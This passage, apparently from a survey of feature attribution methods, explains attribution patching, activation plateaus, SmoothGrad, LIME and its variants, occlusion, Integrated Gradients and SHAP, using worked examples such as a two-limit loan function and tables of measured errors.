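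Kramár and colleagues combine two fixes in a method called AtP\*. For keys and queries, they compute the patched attention weights exactly, including the softmax, and use the gradient to approximate only the effect on the rest of the network. To counter cancellation, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the estimates, which takes one backward pass per layer. In their tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, ordinary attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than the alternatives they tried, and AtP\* did better still. Because AtP\* can still miss components, they also patch random subsets of the low-ranked ones and compare subsets with and without each component. This gives an upper confidence limit on the largest effect they overlooked.

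### Measured errors and corrections

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured attribution patching's error on fourteen combinations of model and task. They took the five components with the largest true effects, averaged the absolute errors of the estimates, and divided by the range of the true effects. The error ranged from 7% to 69%. All the models date from before 2025, and the largest has 9 billion parameters.

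They also tested three corrections. The first adds the leading term that the linear approximation omits, $\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. Computing it takes one additional backward pass. The second, for patches too large for a single correction, divides the path into equal steps and uses the first and second derivatives at the start of each. The third applies Integrated Gradients to the activation by averaging the gradient over several points between $a$ and $a'$. The table gives errors in per cent. In the name task, the model must pick the right person at the end of a sentence about two people.

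| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated Gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2, comparing numbers | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |
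| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too costly |

The logistic example helps explain the pattern in the table. For the move from 6 to −2, the gradient predicts a change of −0.02. Adding the second-order term gives −0.10, still far from the true −0.88. Five steps give −0.92, because the later steps start on the steep part of the curve. On the name task in Pythia-410M, the single correction overshoots and more than doubles the error. In both cases, the successful corrections use information from further along the path, so they are no longer point-wise.

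No correction removes the error on the factual tasks. Averaging the gradient over the entire path would give the patch's exact effect, but averaging over ten points leaves an error of 64% on Pythia-410M. This may be because the score changes within a stretch of the path too narrow for ten points to sample well.

Zhang and Wang trace the error to the network downstream of the patched component. The curvature of the whole network along the patch was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated. This need not contradict Kramár and colleagues' emphasis on the softmax. They found the problem in keys and queries, which feed straight into a softmax, whereas Zhang and Wang patched whole heads and neurons. Correcting for the first non-linearity can therefore work for keys but do little for neurons.

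The second-order term can also help identify unreliable estimates. Zhang and Wang divide its absolute value by that of the first-order estimate and distrust estimates for which the ratio exceeds 0.3. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect on the name task but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. Its ratio was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th. On Pythia-410M, the test flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off. The test also assumes a smooth function, so it does not detect a kink in a ReLU network.

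A different approach uses a few actual patches to correct many estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) observe that the errors on a single prompt tend to share a sign. They patch a representative sample of neurons, take the median error and shift all the unmeasured estimates by it. They use their remaining patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. With 256 patches per layer on the 2024 model Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative, because deriving the shift from the largest estimates nearly doubled the error on two of the three tasks.

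They also use errors from earlier prompts to correct the estimate of a component's average effect on later ones. This lowered the error on factual completion by 75% to 79% for two Qwen models, but raised it by 52% on the name task for one of them. Point-wise estimates therefore have partly systematic errors, though how well these predict errors on new prompts depends on the task and the model.

Other researchers alter the gradient itself. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each neuron's activation by its gradient to find the neurons behind a given output of Llama 3.1 8B, then uses a language model to describe groups of them. It computes the gradient with RelP, which treats each non-linearity as a constant multiplier, fixed by its effect on the current input. For an activation function $g$ that is zero at zero, the multiplier $g(z)/z$ is the average slope between 0 and $z$.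 Llama's activation function, SiLU, has a derivative of zero at its minimum near $z = -1.28$, but the multiplier there is 0.22, so the neuron no longer vanishes from the attribution. The calculation still uses only values from the input being explained, but the slopes are now averages over finite distances. RelP also stops all gradients through queries and keys. This avoids the saturated softmax but leaves out any effect a component has on where the model attends, which AtP\* is designed to recover.

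Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with another modified gradient, GIM, and found GIM less accurate on 12 of 13 tasks. They add that GIM's designers were instead trying to find the connections between components that together sustain a behaviour. A method can do this and still misjudge the size of each component's effect.

### Activation plateaus

Saturation also appears on a larger scale in the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a language model adds its output. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes experiments that move this vector, after the first layer, from its value on one prompt towards its value on another. The model's output hardly changes while the vector stays within a stable region, then changes abruptly at the boundary. Models with random weights have no stable regions, and the boundaries sharpen with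 training and model size.

The path between two prompts typically crosses one boundary between regions of stable output, while hundreds or thousands of the model's internal gates change sign along it. Most of these sign changes therefore have little effect on the output by themselves. Neighbourhoods defined by where the network is nearly linear would be much smaller than the regions where its output is stable.

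In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) measured how far such plateaus extend in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated the residual-stream vector at an early layer towards a chosen direction without changing its length, and recorded how far the vector in the second-to-last layer moved. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this distance exceeds a threshold. A similar measure in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) counts the steps towards a random activation before the distance at layer 11 passes 20.

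The angle needed to break the plateau depends on the direction of rotation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built directions from pairs of sentences that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The models were more sensitive to rotation towards one concept than towards a mixture of two. They summarise this difference with an exponent that is 2 if no direction is special. The exponent was 2.4 for wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B, so the sine of the angle needed to break the plateau is about 6% larger for an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions than for either direction alone. For random directions, the exponent was about 2. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim take this as evidence that models correct small errors in their activations while preserving meaningful signals.

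*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) supports the idea that language models correct perturbations to their activations. Activations from real text withstood perturbation better than random vectors of the same length, and barriers separated the basins around different natural activations.

Activation patching of the residual stream, like the stable-region experiments, moves from one natural activation to another. Attribution patching takes its gradient at the start of that path, inside a plateau, so it should underestimate an effect that arises mostly at the plateau's boundary. This fits Nanda's conjecture, cited by Kramár and colleagues, that attribution patching works less well for whole layers and residual streams than for small components. The underestimation remains an inference, because the plateau experiments mostly measure distances between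 internal states, which don't show whether a particular score rose or fell.

There is also no single radius within which a change counts as small. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried a single threshold for all directions but abandoned it. When they measured the response by the change in the model's output probabilities, the most sensitive directions responded up to 70 times as strongly as the least sensitive, so any common threshold was unreachable in some directions and crossed almost immediately in others.

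## Local neighbourhoods: SmoothGrad, LIME and the width of the region

SmoothGrad and LIME, the two best-known methods with a local neighbourhood, each have a setting for the width of the region.

### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad began as an attempt to clean up saliency maps. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved an image along a path so short that a person could not tell its two ends apart, and plotted the derivative for a single pixel. The derivative changed considerably, although the network classified every image on the path correctly. They concluded that an average of nearby gradients would mean more than the gradient at one point, and proposed this procedure:

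1. Make $n$ copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise, with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, to every feature of every copy.
2. Compute the gradient at each noisy copy.
3. Average the $n$ gradients.

$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal N(0, s^2 I)$$

The noise level $s$ determines which variations in slope are averaged out. For the rippled function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ at $x = \pi/1000$, where the derivative is −9, the expected SmoothGrad score is $1 - 10e^{-(1000s)^2/2}$. The score is −5.1 for $s = 0.001$ and +0.89 when $s$ is 0.003, about half the length of a ripple. Smoothing can also give a saturated feature a nonzero score if the noise reaches the region where the function is steep. For $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$, where the gradient is zero, the score is 0.02 for $s = 0.5$ and 0.16 for $s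 = 1$. Wider noise may also cross a turning point and reverse the sign of the score, as it does for the cubic.

The sample size $n$ affects only how close the average comes to its expected value. On Inception V3, Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in the maps beyond 50 samples. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best maps, though the ideal level depended on the image. They judged the maps by eye, because nobody knows the correct map for a real network. Their evidence shows that smoothing makes maps look more coherent to people. As they acknowledge, the scattered pixels in an unsmoothed map might accurately show what the network does.

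Adding 10% noise to every pixel also moves an image a long way. A noisy copy with $d$ features lies at a distance of about $s\sqrt{d}$ from the original. For an image with 100,000 pixel values, that is as far as switching 1,000 of them from black to white. Some of the noisy values are also invalid, since half the noise added to a white pixel makes it brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad's maps to such values, and puts its proportion as high as 12.6%.

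### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It needs no gradients, only the model's outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explain a prediction as follows:

1. Describe the input by interpretable features, which need not be the model's own. For a text they record whether each word is present, and for an image whether each patch of similar pixels is visible or greyed out. The explained input is then a vector of ones.
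2. Switch off random subsets of these features to make perturbed copies, and run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the explained input.
4. Choose at most $K$ features with the lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero.
5. Fit a linear model on those features to the outputs by weighted least squares. Its coefficients are the attributions.

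The last two steps approximate the solution of

$$\underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $G$ is the set of linear models, $z$ is a perturbed copy and $z'$ is its interpretable version. The penalty $\Omega$ is infinite for a model with more than $K$ non-zero coefficients. For the distance $D$ in the kernel $\pi_x$, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance for images.

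Tables of numbers need another kind of interpretable feature. According to the documentation of the LIME package, the reference implementation divides each numerical column into quartiles by default. The interpretable feature is 1 if a sample falls in the same quartile as the explained input, and 0 otherwise. The package draws 5,000 samples and uses ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero. If the user sets no kernel width, it takes

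$$\sigma = 0.75\sqrt{d},$$

where $d$ is the number of columns. For ten columns this is 2.37.

### Where the samples lie

LIME's reach depends as much on the distribution of its samples as on the kernel width, because the kernel can only reweight samples that have been drawn. For images, *GLIME* (2023) finds that these samples generally lie far from the explained image. The random subsets in step 2 remove half of the patches on average. With the package's default width for images, 0.25 on the cosine distance, an image with half its patches greyed out still has a weight of 0.25.

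For tables, the package by default centres its samples on the mean of the training data. The user has to switch on a separate option to centre them on the explained input. Suppose that the features are standardised, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the user has turned the quartiles off. Multiplying the normal density of the samples by the kernel gives another normal density for each feature, with

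$$\text{mean } \frac{2x}{\sigma^2 + 2}, \qquad \text{variance } \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 2}.$$

For an input at $x = 2$ in a table of ten columns, the weighted samples have a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.86, so the input lies 1.7 standard deviations from the centre of its own neighbourhood.

This displacement can reverse the sign of an attribution. If the output is $(x_1 - 1)^2$, the derivative at the explained input $x_1 = 2$ is +2. But by Stein's lemma, the fitted slope is the mean derivative over the weighted samples, $2(0.52 - 1) \approx -0.95$. Noise centred on the explained input would give +2 at every width, because the derivative of a quadratic is linear and the deviations on either side cancel.

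The default width makes the slope's sign depend even on columns that the model ignores. With three columns, the width is 1.30 and the slope is +0.17. Adding a fourth column that the model ignores raises the width to 1.50 and changes the slope to −0.12.

### C-LIME

C-LIME, a variant for continuous features, removes the displacement. Agarwal and colleagues draw its samples from a Gaussian centred on the explained input and fit a linear model by ordinary least squares. All samples have the same weight, because the Gaussian already places most of them within a known distance in each feature. C-LIME also omits the interpretable features and the limit on the number of coefficients. Its expected output is

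$$\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(a, f(a)\big), \qquad a \sim \mathcal N(x, \Sigma),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the noise. By Stein's lemma, this is also SmoothGrad's expected output, so one width has the same meaning in both methods.

SmoothGrad and C-LIME agree only in expectation, but on three small neural networks, trained on simulated data, company bankruptcies and online shopping, they gave nearly the same scores from about 100 samples. SmoothGrad's scores settled with fewer samples, possibly because its estimates vary less. For a quadratic function, with the same noise level in both methods, the variance of C-LIME's estimate is 2.5 times that of SmoothGrad's, so C-LIME needs 2.5 times as many samples for the same precision.

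Wider noise also makes the explanations of neighbouring inputs more alike. If the model's gradient has length at most $L$, the expected scores at two inputs differ by at most a constant times $L/s$ times the distance between them. Agarwal and colleagues give the constant as 1/2, which is slightly too low, since the constant must be 0.8 for the function $|x|$ near zero. The guarantee weakens as $s$ shrinks, because a narrow average can change quickly from one input to the next.

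### Widths at which a coefficient vanishes

The quartiles in LIME's default settings cause a problem of their own, which appears even if the model is linear. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derive LIME's coefficients in closed form for this case. They assume a linear model $f(x) = a^{\top}x + b$, samples from a Gaussian with the same variance in every feature, and no penalty on the coefficients. They measure distance between the original features, where the package measures it between the interpretable ones, and write the kernel as $\exp(-D^2/2\nu^2)$, so that $\nu$ is $\sigma/\sqrt2$. With enough samples, the coefficient of feature $j$ is close to

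$$\beta_j = \frac{-a_j\,\theta_j}{\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)}.$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the weighted share of samples in the same quartile as the explained input. The quantity $-\theta_j/\alpha_j$ is how far the mean of these samples lies from the mean of all the weighted samples. The formula therefore simplifies to

$$\beta_j = a_j \times \big(\text{mean of } x_j \text{ inside the quartile} - \text{mean of } x_j \text{ outside it}\big).$$

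Garreau and von Luxburg describe LIME's coefficients as proportional to the partial derivatives, and a feature with zero slope does get a coefficient of zero. But the factor of proportionality differs between features and can be negative. When LIME divides features into quartiles, it measures a contribution relative to samples from the other quartiles, so a low income again gets a negative score although its slope is positive.

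In their experiment, the model is $10x_1 - 10x_2$, with eight other features that have no effect. At $\nu = 1$, the coefficients are about 11.4 for $x_1$ and −4.1 for $x_2$, although both slopes have size 10. At $\nu = 0.53$, the coefficient of $x_2$ disappears while that of $x_1$ remains, so a user would conclude that the model ignores $x_2$.

The coefficient vanishes when the centre of the weighted samples coincides with the midpoint of the quartile, because the mean inside then equals the mean outside. For samples with mean $\mu_j$ and variance $\tau^2$ and a quartile from $q_-$ to $q_+$, this happens at

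$$\nu^2 = \tau^2\,\frac{2x_j - q_- - q_+}{q_- + q_+ - 2\mu_j},$$

provided the right side is positive. Take a standardised feature with slope 1 and value 0.5, which is in the quartile from 0 to 0.67. Its coefficient is −0.11 at $\nu = 0.5$, zero at $\nu \approx 0.69$ and +0.13 at $\nu = 1$. About 24% of the values of a normally distributed feature have such a critical width. The others are in the outer quartiles, or on the side of a middle quartile nearer the mean.

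*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) reports the same phenomenon and calls it worrying, because a user would see a positive influence at one kernel width and a negative one at another. Here the sign reverses even though the model's slope is 1 everywhere, so a sign change with kernel width does not by itself show that the model's behaviour changes with distance.

### Narrow kernels and usable fits

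If a model is smooth, a linear fit should improve as the region shrinks. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found in *S-LIME* that LIME's fit can get worse instead. They used LIME, with its quartile binning switched off, to explain a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on a wine dataset. At a kernel width of 0.1, all of LIME's coefficients were zero. Raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features. For the two wines they plotted, the linear fit accounted for at most 60% of the variation in the forest's outputs.

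They trace the null coefficients to the way LIME separates sampling from weighting. The width changes how samples are weighted, but not which samples LIME draws. At a width of 0.1, nearly all of the weight falls on the explained input itself, and a single point does not determine a slope. With on-off features, every altered sample lies at a Euclidean distance of at least 1 from the explained input, so its weight at this width is at most $e^{-100}$.

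Their remedy, s-LIME, uses the width to determine where the samples lie and weights them all equally. For a table, it adds Gaussian noise to the explained input, as C-LIME does, but keeps the limit on the number of features. For an image, instead of switching each patch on or off, it draws a level between $1-\sigma$ and 1 for each patch and blends the patch with black accordingly. It has no version for text, because a word can't be partly present.

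As $\sigma$ goes to zero, the coefficients of s-LIME tend to the gradient with respect to the interpretable features, if the model is differentiable and the number of coefficients is not restricted. For an image, changing the level of a patch changes each of its pixels in proportion to the pixel's own value, so the limit is Gradient × Input, summed over the patch. *Attributions Beyond Neural Networks* conjectures a similar limit for LIME with shrinking perturbations. In its experiments, the pattern of scores came to resemble the gradient, but the scores also became smaller, which the paper attributes to ridge regression. For example, with 5,000 samples, noise of 0.01 and a penalty of 1, the fitted slope is only a third of the true slope.

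Gaudel and colleagues compared the two methods at the widths that gave each its best average fit. The table shows some of their $R^2$ values, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Data and model | s-LIME | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes table, logistic regression | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Diabetes table, random forest | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Compas table, logistic regression | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Compas table, small neural network | 0.79 | 0.31 |
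| Compas table, decision tree | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| FordA time series, ResNet | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Cifar10 images, AlexNet | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| MNIST images, VGG16 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The comparison favours s-LIME more than it should, because each method's fit is measured on its own samples, and a smooth function is easier to fit over a smaller region. Gaudel and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test, which took models simple enough to show which features they use and checked whether the explanations included those features. On the Compas logistic regression, s-LIME found all of them and LIME found 52%. With a decision tree on the same data, the two methods found 66% and 65%.

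Gaudel and colleagues make an exception for piecewise constant models, such as trees and forests. A narrow s-LIME neighbourhood correctly recovers their gradient of zero, so an informative explanation requires a wider region. This exception doesn't cover the near tie for VGG16 on MNIST, since that network isn't piecewise constant.

### Width, sample size and stability

A narrow region also makes LIME's results vary between repeated runs on the same input, which *Green LIME* (2025) calls instability. *GLIME* attributes this instability to very small weights, although Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because of its weights.

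The effective sample size shows how severe the problem is. It is the number of equally weighted samples that would be worth as much as the weighted ones, and a standard formula for it is $(\sum \pi)^2 / \sum \pi^2$. For an input at the mean of $d$ standardised features, with the quartiles off, the expected value is roughly

$$n\left(1 - \frac{4}{(\sigma^2+2)^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

With ten features and 5,000 samples, this number is about 3,500 at the default width, 265 at a width of 1 and 2 at a width of 0.5, which is too few to determine ten slopes and an intercept. With a single feature, it would still be about 2,300 at a width of 0.5.

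*OptiLIME* (2020) found that as the kernel width grows, the fit gets steadily worse and the coefficients become more stable. Gaudel and colleagues found instead that the fit collapsed at small widths. The number of features may explain the conflict, because *OptiLIME* used a dataset with one variable for its demonstration, where even narrow kernels retain many samples, and Gaudel and colleagues used more variables.

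C-LIME solves the problem of lost weight by drawing its samples close to the input. A narrow region may still need more samples, depending on the model. Agarwal and colleagues' theoretical bound for C-LIME requires more samples as the noise shrinks, but in their experiments less noise led to faster convergence. They suspect that the bound is too pessimistic because it covers the worst case. Their networks had smooth activation functions, and a smooth function is nearly linear over a small region, so different sets of samples give similar linear fits.

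For a function with fine ripples, the bound gives the right trend. With 50 samples and noise of 0.1, C-LIME estimates the slope of $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ with a standard error of about 0.01. With noise of 0.005, the standard error is 0.2, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about 20,000 samples. SmoothGrad does worse on this function because the derivatives vary so widely that averaging 50 of them gives a standard error of 1.0 at either noise level, as large as the slope itself.

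Widening the region makes the scores more stable, but they then average over more varied behaviour. Suppose a model outputs 1 between −1 and 1 and 0 elsewhere. At $x = -1$, the expected C-LIME slope is 0.34 with noise of 1 and 0.08 with noise of 2, because the wider noise also reaches the drop at the other edge. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) reports a similar difference between kernel widths of 1 and 2 near the boundaries of a class. More samples would reduce the random error in both slopes but would not bring them closer together. A stable score can also be uninformative, as with the null coefficients for the wine, which would be the same in every run.

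The best width can vary from input to input. For a deep network on a dataset of star brightness over time, Gaudel and colleagues found the best s-LIME widths for three inputs to be 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, the largest 200 times the smallest. For a logistic regression, one width was best for all inputs. *BayLIME* (2020) states that there is no effective way to find the best kernel settings, and *Green LIME* (2025) still describes the choice as under discussion.

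Even the reported default width for LIME varies between publications. For ten columns, the package's documentation implies 2.37 and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* implies 2.74. Gaudel and colleagues give 0.75 regardless of the number of columns, while Garreau and von Luxburg give $0.75d$, where $d$ is the number of columns, which comes to 7.5. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* recommends large widths, including the default, to avoid widths at which coefficients vanish or change sign. However, when the samples are centred on the training data, a large width moves the explanation towards the average input.

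## Global neighbourhoods: baselines, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and SHAP

For a method with a global neighbourhood, the user chooses a baseline rather than a neighbourhood width. The score depends on how the model behaves between that baseline and the explained input, however far apart they are. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and SHAP all work this way, but they evaluate the model at different points between baseline and input.

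*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) compares Integrated Gradients with Shapley values on the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Suppose this function gives the largest loan a bank will grant, in tens of thousands of dollars, where $x_1$ is the limit set by the applicant's income and $x_2$ the limit set by her collateral. An applicant at $(1, 3)$ can borrow 10,000 dollars. The gradient is 1 for income and 0 for collateral, and these slopes hold until the income limit rises above 3 or the collateral limit falls below 1.

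### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces one feature with its baseline value, leaves the others alone and records the change in output:

$$f(x) - f\big(x_{[x_i = b_i]}\big).$$

With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, setting the income limit to 0 lowers the loan from 1 to 0, and so does setting the collateral limit to 0, so both features score 1. The scores add up to 2, although the output differs by only 1 between the input and the baseline.

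The replacement value determines how far from the input occlusion tests the model. If occlusion replaced the collateral limit of 3 with 2 instead of 0, the loan would stay the same and collateral would score 0. For a baseline of zero, Ancona and colleagues rewrite the score as the feature's value times the average slope between zero and that value. The slope for collateral is 1 between 0 and 1 and zero between 1 and 3, so the average is 1/3, and multiplying by 3 gives the score of 1.

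Occlusion measures how much the model's output would change if one feature took its baseline value. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei et al., 2025) therefore treats it as a special case of an individual causal effect. But changing one feature at a time can miss features that substitute for each other. If the bank granted the larger of the two limits, an applicant at $(1, 1)$ would keep her loan after losing either one, so both would score 0, even though she would get no loan if she lost both.

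Ancona and colleagues saw signs of this dependence on scale in a 2017 experiment on a network that classified handwritten digits. They set pixels to zero in the order of their attribution scores. Following the occlusion ranking changed the output more at first, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect. They suggest that a single pixel matters little when its neighbours carry the same information. Occluding larger patches of a photograph also highlighted the main subject, which did not stand out with small patches.

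### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients moves all features together along the straight line from the baseline to the input. It averages each feature's slope on that line and multiplies the average by the feature's displacement:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

On the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 3)$, the income limit is always the smaller one, so income scores $1 \times 1 = 1$ and collateral scores $3 \times 0 = 0$. The baseline $(2, 0)$ represents an applicant with more income and no collateral. On the line from $(2, 0)$ to $(1, 3)$, collateral is the smaller limit for the first half and income for the second, so both slopes average 1/2. Income now scores $-1 \times 1/2 = -0.5$ and collateral scores $3 \times 1/2 = 1.5$.

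The scores depend on the path's shape as well as its starting point. A path from $(0, 0)$ that raises the income limit to 1 before it raises the collateral limit would credit the whole loan to collateral. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by symmetry: it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features when swapping them leaves the function unchanged and they have equal values at both ends of the path.

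A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5% of the integral for most of their networks, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Because Integrated Gradients is complete, they recommend checking that the scores add up to approximately the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline.

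To prove completeness, let $g(\alpha) = f(b + \alpha(x - b))$ be the output along the line. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big).$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

$$f(x) - f(b) = g(1) - g(0) = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x).$$

The proof requires that the output has no jumps along the line and that the chain rule holds at almost every point on it. A ReLU network meets both conditions unless a stretch of the line runs exactly along a kink. A decision tree's output has jumps, and its gradients are zero between them, so every feature would score zero even if the prediction differed from the baseline output.

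*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes completeness as a full accounting of the change in output, which lets one read each score as a portion of that change. With several features, completeness fixes only the total. With one feature, the total is the score:

$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = f(x) - f(b).$$

The functions $x$, $x + \sin(2\pi x)$ and $x - \sin(2\pi x)$ all equal 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$. With a baseline of 0, every complete method therefore gives the feature a score of 1 at $x = 1$ for all three functions, although their slopes there are 1, 7.3 and −5.3. Changing a function near the input does not change the score as long as its value at the input stays the same. Bilodeau and colleagues use this freedom in their impossibility theorem.

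The same holds for each feature of an additive model, $f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$. With a single baseline point $b$, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and SHAP all give feature $j$ the score $f_j(x_j) - f_j(b_j)$. The three methods can disagree only if features interact, as the two limits on the loan do.

### SHAP

SHAP divides the difference in output by adding the features one at a time. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. Let $v(S)$ be the average output when the features in the set $S$ have their explained values and a background distribution $\mu$ supplies the others. For a model with $d$ features, the score is

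$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big], \qquad v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mu}\, f(x_S, Z_{\bar S}).$$

The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. In any ordering, the successive changes add up to the difference between the prediction and the average background output, so SHAP is complete.

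With two features, a feature's score is the average of its effect when added first and its effect when added last. For the loan with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, adding the income limit first changes nothing, because the collateral limit is still 0. Adding it last raises the loan from 0 to 1. Income therefore scores 0.5, and so does collateral. Occlusion measures only the effect of being added last, so it gave each feature a score of 1.

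Now suppose the background consists of two equally common applicants, at $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$. Neither can borrow anything, so the difference to explain is still 1. The table gives the scores for income and collateral, in that order. In the last column, the occlusion and Integrated Gradients scores are averages over the two baselines.

| Method | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (2, 0) | Both applicants |
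|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1, 1 | −1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1, 0 | −0.5, 1.5 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| SHAP | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 1.5 | 0, 1 |

Against the mixed background, SHAP gives income a score of 0, although near this applicant the loan equals the income limit and rises one for one with it. The score is 0 because her income limit is higher than one background applicant's and lower than the other's, so the two comparisons cancel. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) confirms that averaging Integrated Gradients over random baselines preserves completeness, with the mean baseline prediction as the reference. The table shows that the same total can still be divided differently among the features.

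Computing SHAP exactly requires all $2^d$ sets of features. Lundberg and Lee show that a weighted linear regression on on-off features, as in LIME, gives the same scores if a copy with $k$ of the explained values has the weight

$$\frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d - k)}.$$

This kernel does not favour copies close to the explained input. With 15 features, a copy that keeps 14 of the applicant's values has a weight of 1/15, and so does a copy that keeps only one. The weight is infinite when $k$ is 0 or $d$, so the fit must be exact in both cases, which makes the scores complete.

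Each method has a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee prove that SHAP is the only additive method that is complete, gives missing features no credit and never lowers a feature's score when its effect grows. Integrated Gradients is unique among methods that follow a single path, but SHAP with a single-point baseline averages over many paths, one for each ordering of the features. The theorems therefore cannot be used to choose between the scores of $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for the loan, and Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call a preference for either "somewhat subjective".

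### How the baseline changes the question

With past applicants as the baseline, an attribution explains why this applicant's prediction is lower than usual. With only approved applicants, it explains how she differs from people who got a loan. With her own application from last year, it explains what has changed since. The model and the prediction are the same in all three cases, but a feature can score positively in one and negatively in another.

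Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with simulated data in which the outcome is $X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise. The feature $X_2$ has a mean of 2. If a network learns the formula perfectly, $X_2 = 1$ contributes +1 relative to a baseline of zero and −1 relative to a baseline of the mean.

Comparing with the average input also differs from comparing with the average output. The feature $X_3$ is uniform between −1 and 2, so its mean is 0.5 and the mean of its square is 1. At $X_3 = 0.8$ the squared term is 0.64, so its contribution is +0.64 relative to zero, +0.39 relative to the average input ($0.64 - 0.25$) and −0.36 relative to the term's population average ($0.64 - 1$). Lundberg and Lee allow users to replace absent features with their means as a shortcut for computing SHAP values, but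 the shortcut assumes a linear model, and here it gives the wrong sign.

For images and text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a near-zero output and no signal. A black image usually meets both conditions. A near-zero output alone is not enough, because a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can bring a network's score for "elephant" close to zero. With that picture as the baseline, the attributions would partly describe the microscope. For text they use a vector of zeros. It corresponds to no word, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

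A single baseline can also hide a feature. If a feature already has its baseline value, it scores zero under all three methods, because replacing a value with itself changes nothing. Enouen and Liu (2025) note in *InstaSHAP* that this rarely happens with continuous features but easily happens with yes-or-no features, where it can also conceal interactions.

### Filling in the absent features

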